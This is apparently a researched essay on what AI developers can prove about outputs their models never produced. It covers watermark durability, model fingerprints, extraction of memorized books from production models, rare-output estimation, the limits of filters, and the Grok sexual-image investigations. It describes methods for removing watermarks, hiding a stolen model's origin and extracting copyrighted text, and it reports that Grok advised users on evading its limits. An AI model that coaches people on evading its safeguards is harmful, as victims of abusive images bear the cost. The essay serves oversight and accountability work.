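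The developer can still make claims about the service it hosts. OpenAI, which published the open-weight models gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b in August 2025, can search ChatGPT's logs, but it has no logs of what those two models write on other people's machines. A developer that hosts the same model it publishes can claim that its service never delivered an output, if its logs are complete enough. It can also make a history claim that ends on the day of publication, since until then it could have held every copy. After that day, proof that the model generated a picture doesn't show whose copy generated it.

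Stolen weights create the same problem, except that the developer may not know about it. A thief can fine-tune the model, remove some of its weights or reorder them, and *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) notes that such changes can preserve the model's main capabilities while hiding where it came from. Any claim about what a closed model never produced therefore assumes that nobody has copied the weights. If someone ran a stolen copy, the claim could be false even if the developer had complete logs from all its own machines.

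### Watermarks trained into the weights

Users who run the weights themselves can leave out an ordinary text watermark, so researchers have tried to train the mark into the weights. In the most common method, watermark distillation, the model learns to imitate the token probabilities of a watermarked version of itself.

Scharff, Gloaguen and colleagues (2026), in *Making Open-Source Text LLM Watermarks Durable Against Merging*, tested whether a watermark in Llama 3.1 8B survived fine-tuning. They used a detector set to wrongly flag 1% of unmarked texts. Before fine-tuning, it flagged about 98% of the model's texts. After fine-tuning on mathematics or German, it flagged only about 15–25% of texts in the fine-tuned subject and 28–40% of other texts. The fine-tuning was ordinary training to improve the model in those subjects, not an attempt to remove the watermark.

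At a detection rate of 20%, a missing watermark is very weak evidence that the model didn't write a text. If there were a 50% chance that a copy of the model wrote it, finding no watermark would lower that chance only to about 45%.

Merging, which combines the weights of two or more models, also damages watermarks. It is common, with over 40,000 merged models on the sharing site Hugging Face. *Towards Watermarking of Open-Source LLMs* (2025) tested a different kind of watermark, made by slightly altering the weights directly. Detection fell from about 89% to 34% when the marked model was merged in equal parts with its unmarked original. Mild compression may do less damage, according to the paper's account of earlier tests.

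Scharff and colleagues trained models so that the distilled watermark better survives merging. At each training step, they blend the model with its unmarked original and adjust the model so that the blend also carries the watermark. With one merging method, this raised detection by 25 percentage points on average and by up to 51. The technique addresses only merging, though, and someone can still remove the watermark with further fine-tuning. The largest model in the experiments had 8 billion parameters, so the results may not carry over to much larger ones.

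For images, *LoRA-Key* (2026) reports strong detection of its mark on three popular fine-tuned versions of Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open image generator. The mark is in a LoRA, a small set of extra weights that users load alongside the main model. This suits an artist protecting her own LoRA, but someone making illegal images could leave the marked LoRA out.

### Recognizing a modified model

A model fingerprint tests whether one model derives from another. It is unrelated to the image fingerprints that help search an archive. The survey *Implicit Identity Technologies for LLMs* (2026) describes three kinds, which compare the models' weights, their internal activations, or their answers to chosen questions. Only the last kind works well if the suspect model is behind someone else's API.

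Fine-tuning, merging or even a new instruction from the host can weaken many question-based fingerprints, according to *From Bits to Beliefs* (2026). Newer ones do better. *The Shape of Ownership* (2026) introduced a method called PROSE in September, which detected its fingerprint in all 57 tests, covering three models under 19 conditions that included deliberate attacks. PROSE also raised no false alarms on three unmarked models, but three are too few to show much about its false-alarm rate. Even a method with a 60% false-alarm rate would raise none on three models about 6% of the time.

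Another fingerprint uses the pattern of activity inside a model when it refuses a request. *A Behavioral Fingerprint for Large Language Models* (2026) found that breaking a model's safety training reduced its similarity to the original to about 0.5, while unrelated models had a similarity of nearly zero. People who want forbidden outputs are likely to break that training, so the fingerprint would be weaker in the cases that matter most, though apparently still usable.

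If police seized a computer with an image generator on it, a reliable fingerprint could help a developer show that the generator didn't come from its model. A match would show that it did, but neither result would reveal which images the generator had produced.

### Calculating the probability of a text

Anyone with the weights can calculate how likely a model is to write a given text after a given prompt. They run the prompt and the text through the model once and multiply the probabilities of the text's tokens. This needs no sampling, so it works even for texts that would never turn up in a test.

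Small differences in the probability of each token make an enormous difference to the whole:

| Probability of each token | Chance of the exact 100-token text | Average attempts per copy |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 8 in 10³¹ | 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| 0.9 | 0.0027% | 38,000 |
| 0.99 | 37% | 2.7 |
| 0.999 | 90% | 1.1 |

A model that predicts only half of an article's tokens correctly, on average, will never reproduce the article in practice. To have a realistic chance, it has to assign a probability close to 1 to the correct token at almost every step, which for a long and distinctive passage usually means it has memorized the passage.

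If a newspaper alleges that an open model outputs its article after a certain prompt, both sides can run the calculation and should get nearly the same answer. With a closed model, only the developer or an auditor with access to the weights can run it. In principle, the developer could prove the result to everyone else with a proof of inference.

### Outputs that a setting makes impossible

A model that samples from its whole vocabulary can produce almost any text, because the formula that turns its scores into probabilities never gives exactly zero, though a computer may round the smallest probabilities to zero.

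Many services discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Under top-*k* sampling, the software keeps the *k* most probable tokens, sets the probabilities of all others to zero and scales up the kept probabilities so that they add to 1. Suppose a model gives "cold" a probability of 0.6, "wet" 0.3 and "odd" 0.1. With *k* = 2, "odd" drops to zero, "cold" rises to 0.67 and "wet" to 0.33. The service then cannot produce any text that requires "odd" at that point.

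Anyone with the weights can check such a negative claim. With *k* = 40, a developer could point out that the 37th token of the disputed article ranks 212th at that point, and a critic could confirm it in seconds. The claim doesn't depend on logs, and it covers every run of that model with that prompt and setting, including future runs and runs on other people's computers. Rounding can swap the tokens ranked 40th and 41st, so the excluded token should rank well below the cutoff. Software can also split the same text into tokens in different ways, so a careful proof would cover each one.

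However, the claim holds only for a given prompt and setting, and anyone who has the weights can change both. It also covers only the exact text. Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, looked for passages of *The Great Gatsby* in Llama 2 70B. With *k* = 40, they found 1,289 passages that the model could not reproduce exactly after the preceding text, but had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing within five small edits, which can be as trivial as a space after a dash. For the most extreme passages, that chance was over 85%. A developer could truthfully say that the model can't output such a passage exactly, even though a user would get a near-copy on most attempts.

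Checking every near-copy is impractical, because a 50-token passage has over a trillion variants with no more than two tokens replaced. The study instead follows the 20 most probable continuations at each step and adds up the probabilities of the near-copies it finds. This gives a guaranteed minimum for the total probability of a near-copy and takes about as much computation as 20 samples, whereas plain sampling could need 100,000 samples for a reliable estimate. An accuser can use this minimum, but a developer making a denial needs a maximum, and the one this method gives is often too high to be useful.

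### Memorized books

*Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* applied the probability calculation to 200 books and 14 models. The researchers moved through each book ten characters at a time. At each step, they gave the model 50 tokens from the book and calculated the probability that it would produce the next 50, with *k* = 40.

The results depended heavily on the book. For Llama 3.1 70B, passages with at least a 50% chance of exact reproduction covered 43% of the first *Harry Potter* book, but only 0.12% of *Sandman Slim*, a novel by one of the writers who sued Meta. When the researchers gave Llama only the first few words of *Harry Potter* and used greedy decoding, it wrote out nearly the whole book. Across the whole collection of books, only about 0.6% of passages had even a 0.1% chance of exact reproduction. A developer could accurately quote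 that average, but it would be almost useless for judging how much of *Harry Potter* the model can reproduce.

A match can also mean that the text was easy to predict. In *Extractable Memorization From First Principles*, Cooper and colleagues therefore compare training text with similar text from outside the training data. On Wikipedia, OLMo 2 32B exactly completed 7.5% of ten-token passages from its training data, compared with about 1.8% of passages from articles written after its training ended. About a quarter of the apparent copying could be ordinary prediction. With 50-token passages, matches on unseen text almost disappeared.

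Measured against a newer book by the same author, 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code* counted as memorized by Llama 3.1 70B. Passages that would almost certainly appear within 100,000 attempts covered only 12.3% of the book, so most of what the model had memorized would practically never reach a reader. A passage that fails the memorization test may still be in the weights and come out with a different prompt.

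Courts may differ on which of the two measures matters. *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (Lemley and Cooper, 2026) describes two recent rulings. A German court found that ChatGPT incorporated a copy of song lyrics, while a British court found that Stable Diffusion was not itself a copy of the photographs in dispute. Lemley and Cooper expect American courts to find a copy in a model only if the work is straightforward to extract.

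Outsiders can't calculate probabilities for most commercial models, so they have to ask for the text and see what comes back. *Extracting books from production language models* did this in August and September 2025 with four services of the time. In the best run for each, the researchers recovered the following shares of the first *Harry Potter* book, nearly word for word:

| Model | Share of the book recovered |
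|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% |

The table does not rank the models, because the settings differed between them. Most runs on the 11 copyrighted books tested recovered 10% or less of the book. *Extracting books from production language models* reports that the researchers told the companies in September and waited 90 days before publishing, and that the procedure still worked on some of the systems at the end of that period.

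GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter. An outsider can't tell whether the rest of the book was missing from the weights or the service was withholding it. As Lemley and Cooper note, a service can withhold text that its model has memorized, so a refusal is poor evidence about the model.

### Estimating outputs too rare to see

Most capability claims concern a kind of output, such as instructions for a weapon, and nobody can list every text of that kind and add up the probabilities. Developers test samples of the model's output instead, but a sample with no such text gives only an upper bound on how often the model produces it. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024) points out that such a sample can't distinguish a rate of 10⁻¹⁰ from one of 10⁻²⁰.

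Asking a model the same question many times can give a very different picture of what it could produce than asking once. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 undisguised harmful requests to five models. For each request, they recorded one answer under greedy decoding and 10,000 randomly sampled answers, then used a classifier to judge which were harmful.

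| Model | Requests with a harmful greedy answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

These models are small, and with so many answers, the classifier may have wrongly flagged some as harmful. Still, a developer that tested Llama 3.1 8B once per request would have seen five harmful answers and missed the risk on more than 200 other requests.

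Drawing 10,000 samples per request takes a lot of compute, so Angell and colleagues use a shortcut called importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it often gives harmful answers, then weight each answer by how likely the original model is to write it relative to the altered one. Suppose 400 of 1,000 answers from the altered model are harmful, and the original is on average 0.00025 times as likely to write them. The estimated rate for the original is 400 × 0.00025 / 1,000, or one in 10,000. The method matched brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, but it requires access to the model's weights. The estimate will also probably be too low if the original occasionally gives some kind of harmful answer that the altered model never does.

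Another approach is to extrapolate from a small set of test queries. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, calculated the probability that each query would draw dangerous information from a model. The highest probabilities rose in a regular way as they added queries, so they fitted a line to the top ten and extended it. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were correct to within a factor of ten. That error might be acceptable to a developer deciding what to fix first, but it is large for evidence in a dispute. The forecasts also assume that real users send the same kinds of queries as the testers. A service that receives a billion queries a day would need a forecast far beyond 90,000.

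*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that works without the weights by breaking a rare event into stages. If one prompt in ten draws an unusually long answer, one in ten of those draws a longer one, and so on, four stages reach an event with a probability of one in 10,000. At each stage the method generates new prompts similar to those that passed, so it needs as few as 200 queries in total. Eshra and colleagues tested it on overlong and repetitive answers from 12 models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. They drew the prompts from an artificial distribution and warn that the results don't estimate how often such answers occur in real use.

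*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) aims to estimate rates as low as one in a billion. Even if such estimates become reliable, a service with a billion requests a day would still average about one event a day at that rate.

### What a filter can guarantee

A developer might try to reduce a low rate of forbidden outputs to zero by filtering them. Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) prove in *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* that if a model can produce every finite text, a filter that blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one exists only if the policy is decidable. A policy is decidable if some program can always determine whether a text breaks it.

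The proof turns the filter into a program that decides whether any given text violates the policy. The program tries prompts and seeds in order until the model produces the text, then checks whether the filter blocks it. If the filter never makes a mistake, the program answers correctly for every text, so the policy must be decidable. Some policies are undecidable. For example, no program can determine, for every possible piece of code, whether running it would eventually delete a file, so no filter can perfectly enforce a ban on code that does.

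The theorem has limited practical effect. It doesn't show how often filters make mistakes, and it doesn't rule out perfect filters for outputs of limited length, since in principle someone could list every forbidden text. A ban on exact words is also decidable. A service that checks every answer for 50-word runs from a newspaper's archive and blocks any it finds could reasonably claim that it never prints one. That claim wouldn't cover paraphrases, and a user running open weights could delete the filter.

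Computing time also limits filtering. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) shows that for some models, no efficient filter can distinguish certain harmful prompts from harmless ones. It also describes a setting in which filtering the outputs would take an impractical amount of computing. These results prove that such models exist, but they don't show that every commercial model is one of them.

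When a rule against ever producing some output depends on the output's meaning or effect, Amer and colleagues recommend replacing it with a tolerated error rate under stated conditions of use and against a stated adversary. Testing can support a claim about such a rate. For example, a developer could report that one version of its model, sampling from the top 40 tokens, produced no match under a published rule in 3 million answers to prompts drawn at random from March's traffic. By the rule of three, the rate for prompts like March's would be below about one in a million, with 95% confidence. That bound would not cover someone who deliberately searches for a prompt that produces a match. Angell and colleagues found that even harmless rewording could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude.

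## What regulators and courts have demanded so far

No authority appears to have required an AI developer to prove that its model never generated something. The Grok case is the best test of this, because the denials were public, outsiders counted the images, and authorities in Britain, the European Union and the United States all responded. Those authorities have demanded safeguards, records and accurate answers. Oregon and Virginia also want penalties for what the company told the public about its safeguards.

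### What the company said about Grok

Baltimore sued over Grok in March 2026. According to StateScoop, the city traces the surge in images to August 2025, when X made a clothing-removal feature free to its users, and to the release of Grok 4.1 in November, which expanded image editing. Users could reply to a stranger's photo on X, tag the @grok account and ask for an altered version. On December 31, Musk joined a trend called "put her in a bikini" by posting a Grok picture of himself in a bikini. By January the trend had spread across the platform.

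On January 14, Musk posted that he knew of "literally zero" naked underage images. The same day, X's Safety account said that technical measures now prevented the @Grok account on X from editing images of real people to show them in revealing clothing, as Silverman reports. Unlike Musk's post, this was a claim about a safeguard, and it covered only one account. Grok also had its own app and website, so the statement could have been true even if the app still made the same kind of pictures.

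The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, had changed its position by the time the two states sued in November. It conceded in a statement that people had found ways to misuse Grok's image generator earlier in the year. It also said that Grok's protections "are designed to refuse" requests for explicit images of minors or real people, and that classifiers screen every prompt and check every output. A system designed to refuse can still fail, so illegal images would not disprove the first claim, however many Grok produced. The claim about classifiers is more useful to an investigator, because a company that checks every output could report how many its classifier has flagged, though the statement did not include that number.

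### How outsiders counted the images

The publishers suing OpenAI needed a court order to see ChatGPT's outputs, but researchers studying Grok could collect its images from X, where Grok posted them publicly. The images were also clearly genuine, because they came from Grok's own account rather than an accuser's screenshots.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that campaigns against online abuse, drew a random sample of 20,000 from about 4.6 million images that Grok generated between December 29, 2025, and January 8, 2026. It estimated that about 3 million of the 4.6 million were sexualized and that about 23,000 of those appeared to show children. Working backwards, the second figure must rest on about 100 images:

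23,000 × 20,000 / 4,600,000 = 100

The standard 95% range for a count of 100 is about 81 to 122, which puts the total between roughly 19,000 and 28,000. The sampling error for the 3 million estimate is only about 30,000 either way. Reports differ on the period covered. The Record's *State AGs sue SpaceX for Grok chatbot’s generation of non-consensual sexual images* (2026) gives eight days, but the rates that Oregon cites, 190 sexualized images a minute and one of a child every 41 seconds, match the totals only if the period was 11 days.

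Classification is a bigger source of doubt than sampling. If the matching rule had wrongly flagged one in 400 of the other images as sexualized pictures of children, that would account for 50 of the 100, and the true total would be nearer 11,500. Someone also has to judge how old an invented person looks, and "sexualized" is a broader category than "illegal". Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, writes of "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse material, which treats the estimate as a minimum and assumes that every image counted was illegal.

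The research group AI Forensics examined 50,000 tweets mentioning Grok from December 25 to January 1. Computer Weekly's *Ofcom begins investigation of explicit image generation on Grok* reports that 53% contained people in "minimal attire". Of these images, 81% showed people presenting as women and 2% showed people who appeared to be 18 or younger. Google's Gemini model estimated the ages, and the cutoff includes 18-year-olds, who are adults. If the 2% refers only to the images with minimal attire, it comes to about 1% of the whole, twice the Center's rate of 0.5%. The two groups used different definitions and partly different dates, so a twofold difference is not surprising, but it shows how much the rate depends on what counts as a match.

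Both counts include only pictures posted on X, not those that people made in the Grok app and didn't post. Even a perfect count of the posts would therefore give only a minimum for what Grok generated.

These errors matter less for refuting a denial than for setting a fine. The Center's study counted roughly 100 sexualized images of children, so a claim that Grok had made none could be true only if every one of them was counted by mistake. Musk's narrower statement is harder to refute, because the published figures count sexualized images whether or not the person is clothed, and they don't show what Musk knew.

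Oregon's complaint also cites reports to the CyberTipline, the American clearinghouse for suspected child exploitation. According to Silverman's account of the complaint, xAI and X Corp. together filed 116,850 reports in December 2025 and 220,234 the following month. These totals are a poor measure of how many images were generated, because a report may concern a photograph that a user uploaded, and a company that starts looking harder will file more reports. The state also says that fewer than a tenth of xAI's reports since 2025 initially gave investigators enough information to act on.

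### What the investigators asked for

Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator, contacted X on January 5, 2026, gave it four days to explain what it was doing to protect users, and opened an investigation on January 12. Ofcom is investigating whether X properly assessed the risk of illegal content, took proportionate measures to keep people from encountering it, and removed it quickly. The fact that Grok made illegal images does not by itself prove that X failed on any of these points, and X could have failed on the first even if Grok had made none.

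Ofcom's *Investigation into X, and scope of the Online Safety Act* (February 2026) explains that the regulator could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the standalone Grok service. The Act mainly covers material that users share with each other or find through search, and a picture that a chatbot makes for one person is usually neither. The same day, the Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, opened its own investigation into X and xAI, including whether they built in appropriate safeguards against harmful images.

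Ofcom's investigation of X was still open on October 14, when the regulator last updated *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). Ofcom had narrowed the case to illegal content after X fixed a separate problem with age checks on pornography. It had not issued a provisional finding and hoped to publish more before the end of the year.

California came closest to ordering a model's operator to stop producing a kind of output entirely. On January 16, Attorney General Rob Bonta demanded that xAI immediately stop creating non-consensual sexual images and sexual images of anyone who is, or appears to be, under 18. But he asked for little evidence. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), the company had five days to confirm "the steps it is taking". xAI could have met that request by describing a new filter,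 whether or not the filter worked.

Later that month, a group of 35 attorneys general went further and wanted xAI to explain how it would ensure that Grok was "no longer capable" of producing such images, according to KRMG's *OK AG, along with 34 others, sign letter* (2026). This seems to be the only claim about capability that any authority in this case has requested. A company can't prove it literally for a model that samples at random, although it could show that a given set of attacks fails. The group also wanted assurances that xAI's new safeguards were "effective, durable, and consistently enforced", in the words of the Washington State Attorney General. Showing that safeguards are durable takes repeated testing, because a filter can stop working after an update.

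The same letter asked xAI to eliminate the images that Grok had already produced. Deleting them would help the victims, but it would also leave a later auditor with fewer images to count unless the company first kept a record of what it deleted.

On January 8 the European Commission ordered X to keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of 2026. Such an order stops a company from destroying what it has, but it doesn't require the company to show anything and can't recover outputs that nobody stored. On January 26 the Commission opened a formal investigation under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. The act requires the largest platforms to assess the risks of their services and adopt "reasonable, proportionate and effective mitigation measures".

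As of December 3, the Commission had not decided the case. Vergnolle argues that X's risk assessments are themselves a failure, because none of its three annual reports mentioned Grok and one classified the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". If the Commission agrees, it could find a breach based on the reports alone, without establishing how many images Grok made.

### Suits over the safety claims

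According to Insurance Journal (2026), Baltimore alleges that xAI broke consumer protection law by promoting Grok as a safe, general-purpose assistant. Oregon and Virginia took a similar approach when they sued on November 23. Oregon alleges that the companies violated its Unlawful Trade Practices Act by misrepresenting Grok's safety features and failing to disclose known risks. The states object in particular to the promise of "zero tolerance" for child sexual exploitation. They want injunctions, civil penalties, legal costs and the return of illegal profits.

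To win on this ground, a state has to show that a statement misled consumers. It doesn't need a complete history of Grok's outputs, and showing that most of them were harmless isn't enough of a defense for the company. Much of the evidence is about whether particular safeguards existed. Oregon alleges that Grok lacked adequate testing before release, adequate filters on prompts and outputs, independent evaluations, and effective monitoring of how users got around its restrictions. The company answers that classifiers check every prompt and output. Both could be right about different months, and dated records of which software was running would resolve much of the dispute.

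The Record reports that Musk assured the public and regulators that Grok could no longer generate such images. The states allege that it still can, and that its responses even include advice on how to get around its limits. Silverman adds that Oregon relies on tests and investigations carried out after X announced its January measures. A few reproducible examples would be enough to refute Musk's claim about Grok's capability.

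The states filed less than two weeks before this account's latest sources, so no court has ruled on these arguments.

### What the laws require

The laws that apply to denials like these differ in wording, but none requires a developer, as a condition of offering a model, to prove that the model has never produced a forbidden output.

| Law | Operative words | Applies |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 5 | "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" | Since December 2, 2026 |
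| EU AI Act, Article 12 | "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" | From December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| UK Online Safety Act | "take or use proportionate measures"; no information "false in a material respect" | Already in force |
| US Federal Trade Commission Act, section 5 | no "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" | Already in force |
| California SB 53 | no "materially false or misleading statement" | Since January 1, 2026 |
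| EU Product Liability Directive, Article 10 | defect presumed if the defendant "fails to disclose relevant evidence" | Products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

The most recent demand is the EU's ban on AI systems that make non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material. Legislators added it to the AI Act this year, partly in response to "nudification" apps. A provider violates the ban in only two situations, which Jarovsky quotes in full, so the ban does not require zero such outputs. In the first, the provider intended the system to make such material. In the second, the material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that needs no significant technical modification, and the system lacks adequate safeguards.

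So a single illegal image doesn't by itself put the provider in breach. If an inspector enters the prompt from a complaint 50 times and never gets the image again, it may not count as reproducible. If it comes back every third time, the inspector goes on to assess the safeguards. Under a recital of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the amending law, safeguards are adequate if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. The provider therefore needs evidence, but that evidence can be a low rate, like the tolerated error rates that Amer and colleagues recommend.

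The regulation doesn't specify how low. The Commission is consulting on draft guidelines until January 8, 2027, according to Techkoll's *EU förbjuder AI-appar som skapar sexuella bilder utan samtycke från i dag* (2026). If the guidelines included a number, or even an agreed way of testing, the rule would be much easier to apply. For a large company, Jarovsky puts the maximum fine at €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

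The recital also makes some allowance for developers that publish their weights. Once someone gets around the safeguards, the provider must take corrective measures, but only ones that are reasonable given how it released the system. A company that runs its model on a website can change its filter the same day, but a developer that published its weights can't change the thousands of copies people have already downloaded.

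### Duties to keep records

The AI Act requires "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants, assess creditworthiness or help control borders, to record events automatically. Providers and the organizations that use these systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, and a regulator can obtain them from the provider by making a reasoned request.

Legislators have postponed these duties, which were due to apply to most such systems in August 2026. The new date for stand-alone systems is December 2, 2027, according to the European Parliament (2026). For AI built into products with their own EU safety rules, such as machinery or medical devices, the new date is August 2, 2028, according to EDRi's *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026).

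Even then, they would be little help in a case like Grok's, because a general chatbot or image generator usually isn't a high-risk system. The logs also don't have to contain every output. They must cover events that help identify risks and monitor how the system works, so a log could record only that a system ran at 10:14 without an error. The Act is most specific about systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other biometric data, whose logs must include the input data for searches that led to a match. A provider can therefore comply without keeping the images that didn't match, and nobody could then recheck those images for people the system had missed.

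Six months is also a short time to keep logs. Someone who discovers a fake nude of herself a year after it was made could find that the provider has lawfully deleted the log. The EU's marking rules do not fill this gap, because the code of practice leaves logging optional. The broadest demands for records of a model's outputs have come from a court, which ordered OpenAI to preserve and hand over ChatGPT logs. Those orders also concerned existing evidence and did not require OpenAI to prove that copying never happened.

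### Penalties for false answers

Investigators can ask a developer direct questions and punish false answers, even if they can't demand proof that its model never produced something. Ofcom sent X legally binding information requests within a week of opening its case, and says companies must answer in "an accurate, complete and timely way" or expect fines. The Online Safety Act also makes it a crime to knowingly or recklessly give Ofcom materially false information in response to such a request.

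Suppose Ofcom asks X how many illegal images Grok posted in January. X searches only the posts that users reported, finds nothing and answers "none". If Grok posted illegal images that users didn't report, the answer is false, and X may have been reckless to give it. The safe answer is narrower: "We searched 40,000 reported posts with this classifier and found none." The penalty therefore gives X a reason to make a record claim instead of a history claim. Ofcom can then ask about the posts that X didn't search.

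American consumer protection law has a similar effect on public statements. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act bans deceptive practices, and since the 1980s the commission has required companies to have a "reasonable basis" before making an objective advertising claim. An advertisement promising that a model "has never produced an illegal image" would therefore need evidence behind it. A clean sample of 20 million outputs from 40 billion wouldn't be enough, because the remaining outputs could still include thousands of illegal images. This is the closest American law comes to requiring proof of non-generation, and a company can avoid the requirement by not making the claim. It is less clear that an executive's angry reply on social media counts as advertising.

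The commission is now examining AI companies under these powers. On October 14 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic formal demands for documents about safety incidents, as Axios first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). Each demand runs to more than 50 pages and also covers safeguards, marketing materials and privacy policies, according to Bot Mutiny's summary of that story, *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (2026). Investigators can use the incident files and marketing materials to compare what a company knew with what it told its customers. On October 26 the commission also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

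California's SB 53, which regulates developers of the most powerful models, bans materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. The law defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident of certain kinds, including expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon. A developer that falsely denied its model had given such help could face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation if it is among the largest developers. The law would not cover a false denial about sexual images or copied articles. It exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake after a proper search shouldn't lead to a fine.

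### When the developer has to rebut

The EU's new Product Liability Directive could leave a developer having to disprove a claim. It treats software, including AI, as a product and lets people seek compensation for harm that a defective product causes. National laws implementing it are due by December 9, 2026.

Say that a woman develops a diagnosed depression after a sexual fake of her circulates at work. She sues the company whose image generator she believes produced it, and the company replies that its model made no such image. The claim would proceed roughly as follows:

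1. She presents enough facts and evidence to make her claim plausible, for example a watermark or a coworker's admission.
2. At her request, the court orders the company to disclose relevant evidence "at its disposal", within what is necessary and proportionate and with protection for trade secrets.
3. If the company fails to disclose it, the court presumes that the product was defective.
4. If the company does disclose it but technical complexity still makes her case excessively difficult to prove, the court presumes a defect, a causal link or both, provided she shows that they are likely.
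5. The company may rebut any of these presumptions.

A company that denies its model made the image is disputing the causal link. If the court presumes that link, the company has to produce evidence that the image came from somewhere else. It could try to do this by searching a complete log or by showing that someone forged its watermark. The presumption does shift the burden to the company, but only for one picture and one claimant, so the company would not have to account for everything else its model had made.

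The rule is less clear about missing logs. A company that deleted its outputs on a normal schedule can argue that they aren't at its disposal, so it hasn't failed to disclose anything. But it would then have little evidence to rebut a presumption under the fourth step. Courts will have to decide whether deleting the logs helps or hurts the company, and their answer will affect how long providers want to keep them.

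Many people with a grievance can't use the directive. It covers only death, physical injury, medically recognized psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of personal data files. A newspaper can't sue under it over a copied article, and a violation of privacy isn't enough by itself. The directive also doesn't apply to free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, which may exclude some models with open weights. And because it covers only products put on the market after December 9, 2026, the people in the pictures that Grok posted in January can't use it.

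## Which negative claims a regulator can demand

Nuclear inspectors and financial auditors already have to check negative claims. Inspectors judge whether a country is hiding uranium or an enrichment plant, and auditors judge whether a company has left debts out of its accounts. Neither can prove that nothing is hidden, but governments and investors still rely on their reports.

### Nuclear inspectors and undeclared material

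Most countries have promised not to build nuclear weapons and must declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog. Inspectors distinguish a correct declaration, in which every listed item is there, from a complete one, which leaves nothing out. They can check correctness by weighing uranium, counting fuel assemblies and sealing containers. Until the early 1990s they checked little else. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had built a secret nuclear program while passing routine inspections of the sites it had declared.

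Since then the agency has also looked for undeclared activity. It compares what a country declares with what inspectors find and with outside information, such as satellite images, trade records and scientific papers. For example, it would notice a discrepancy if a country that had declared no enrichment plant bought centrifuge parts. Many countries have accepted an Additional Protocol, an agreement that opens more places and records to inspectors. In 2025 the agency carried out nearly 3,000 verifications in the field, checked more than 24,000 seals, ran nearly 1,400 cameras and acquired more than 2,800 satellite images, according to Xinhua's *IAEA safeguards symposium opens with focus on innovation, resilience, shared responsibility* (2026). If the agency finds no discrepancy, it reports "no indication" of undeclared activity. IAEA's *Safeguards Statement for 2023* (2024) used this wording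 for 74 countries.

How much the IAEA can conclude about a country depends on the access its inspectors have. For 2024, it concluded that all nuclear material in 75 countries remained in peaceful activities. For 61 others with the same agreements in force, it drew this conclusion only about declared material, because it was still evaluating whether anything was undeclared. It drew no conclusion for 15 countries with an outdated agreement that limits what inspectors can learn.

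In 2025 the IAEA concluded that Iran had run an undeclared nuclear program until the early 2000s, some two decades earlier. Its inspectors had found particles of man-made uranium at three undeclared sites, even though Iran had tried to clean up the sites.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to as much as 60%, not far from weapons grade, when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear facilities in June 2025. A year later, in *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the agency could give no information on the size or whereabouts of Iran's enriched uranium. It had already told Iran that without declarations and access it could not conclude that nobody had diverted the material. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reported that in November inspectors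 still had not seen an enrichment plant at Isfahan that Iran declared in 2025. Inspectors can't find evidence of anything at a site they can't enter, so the agency withholds its conclusion instead of reporting a clean result.

### Auditors and missing debts

A company may leave a bill out of its accounts to look financially healthier, and checking every entry in the ledger won't reveal the omission. Auditors therefore start with evidence from outside the ledger. They might find a January payment for a $50,000 delivery made on December 20, then check whether the December accounts list that debt. They also write to suppliers, including some the company says it owes nothing.

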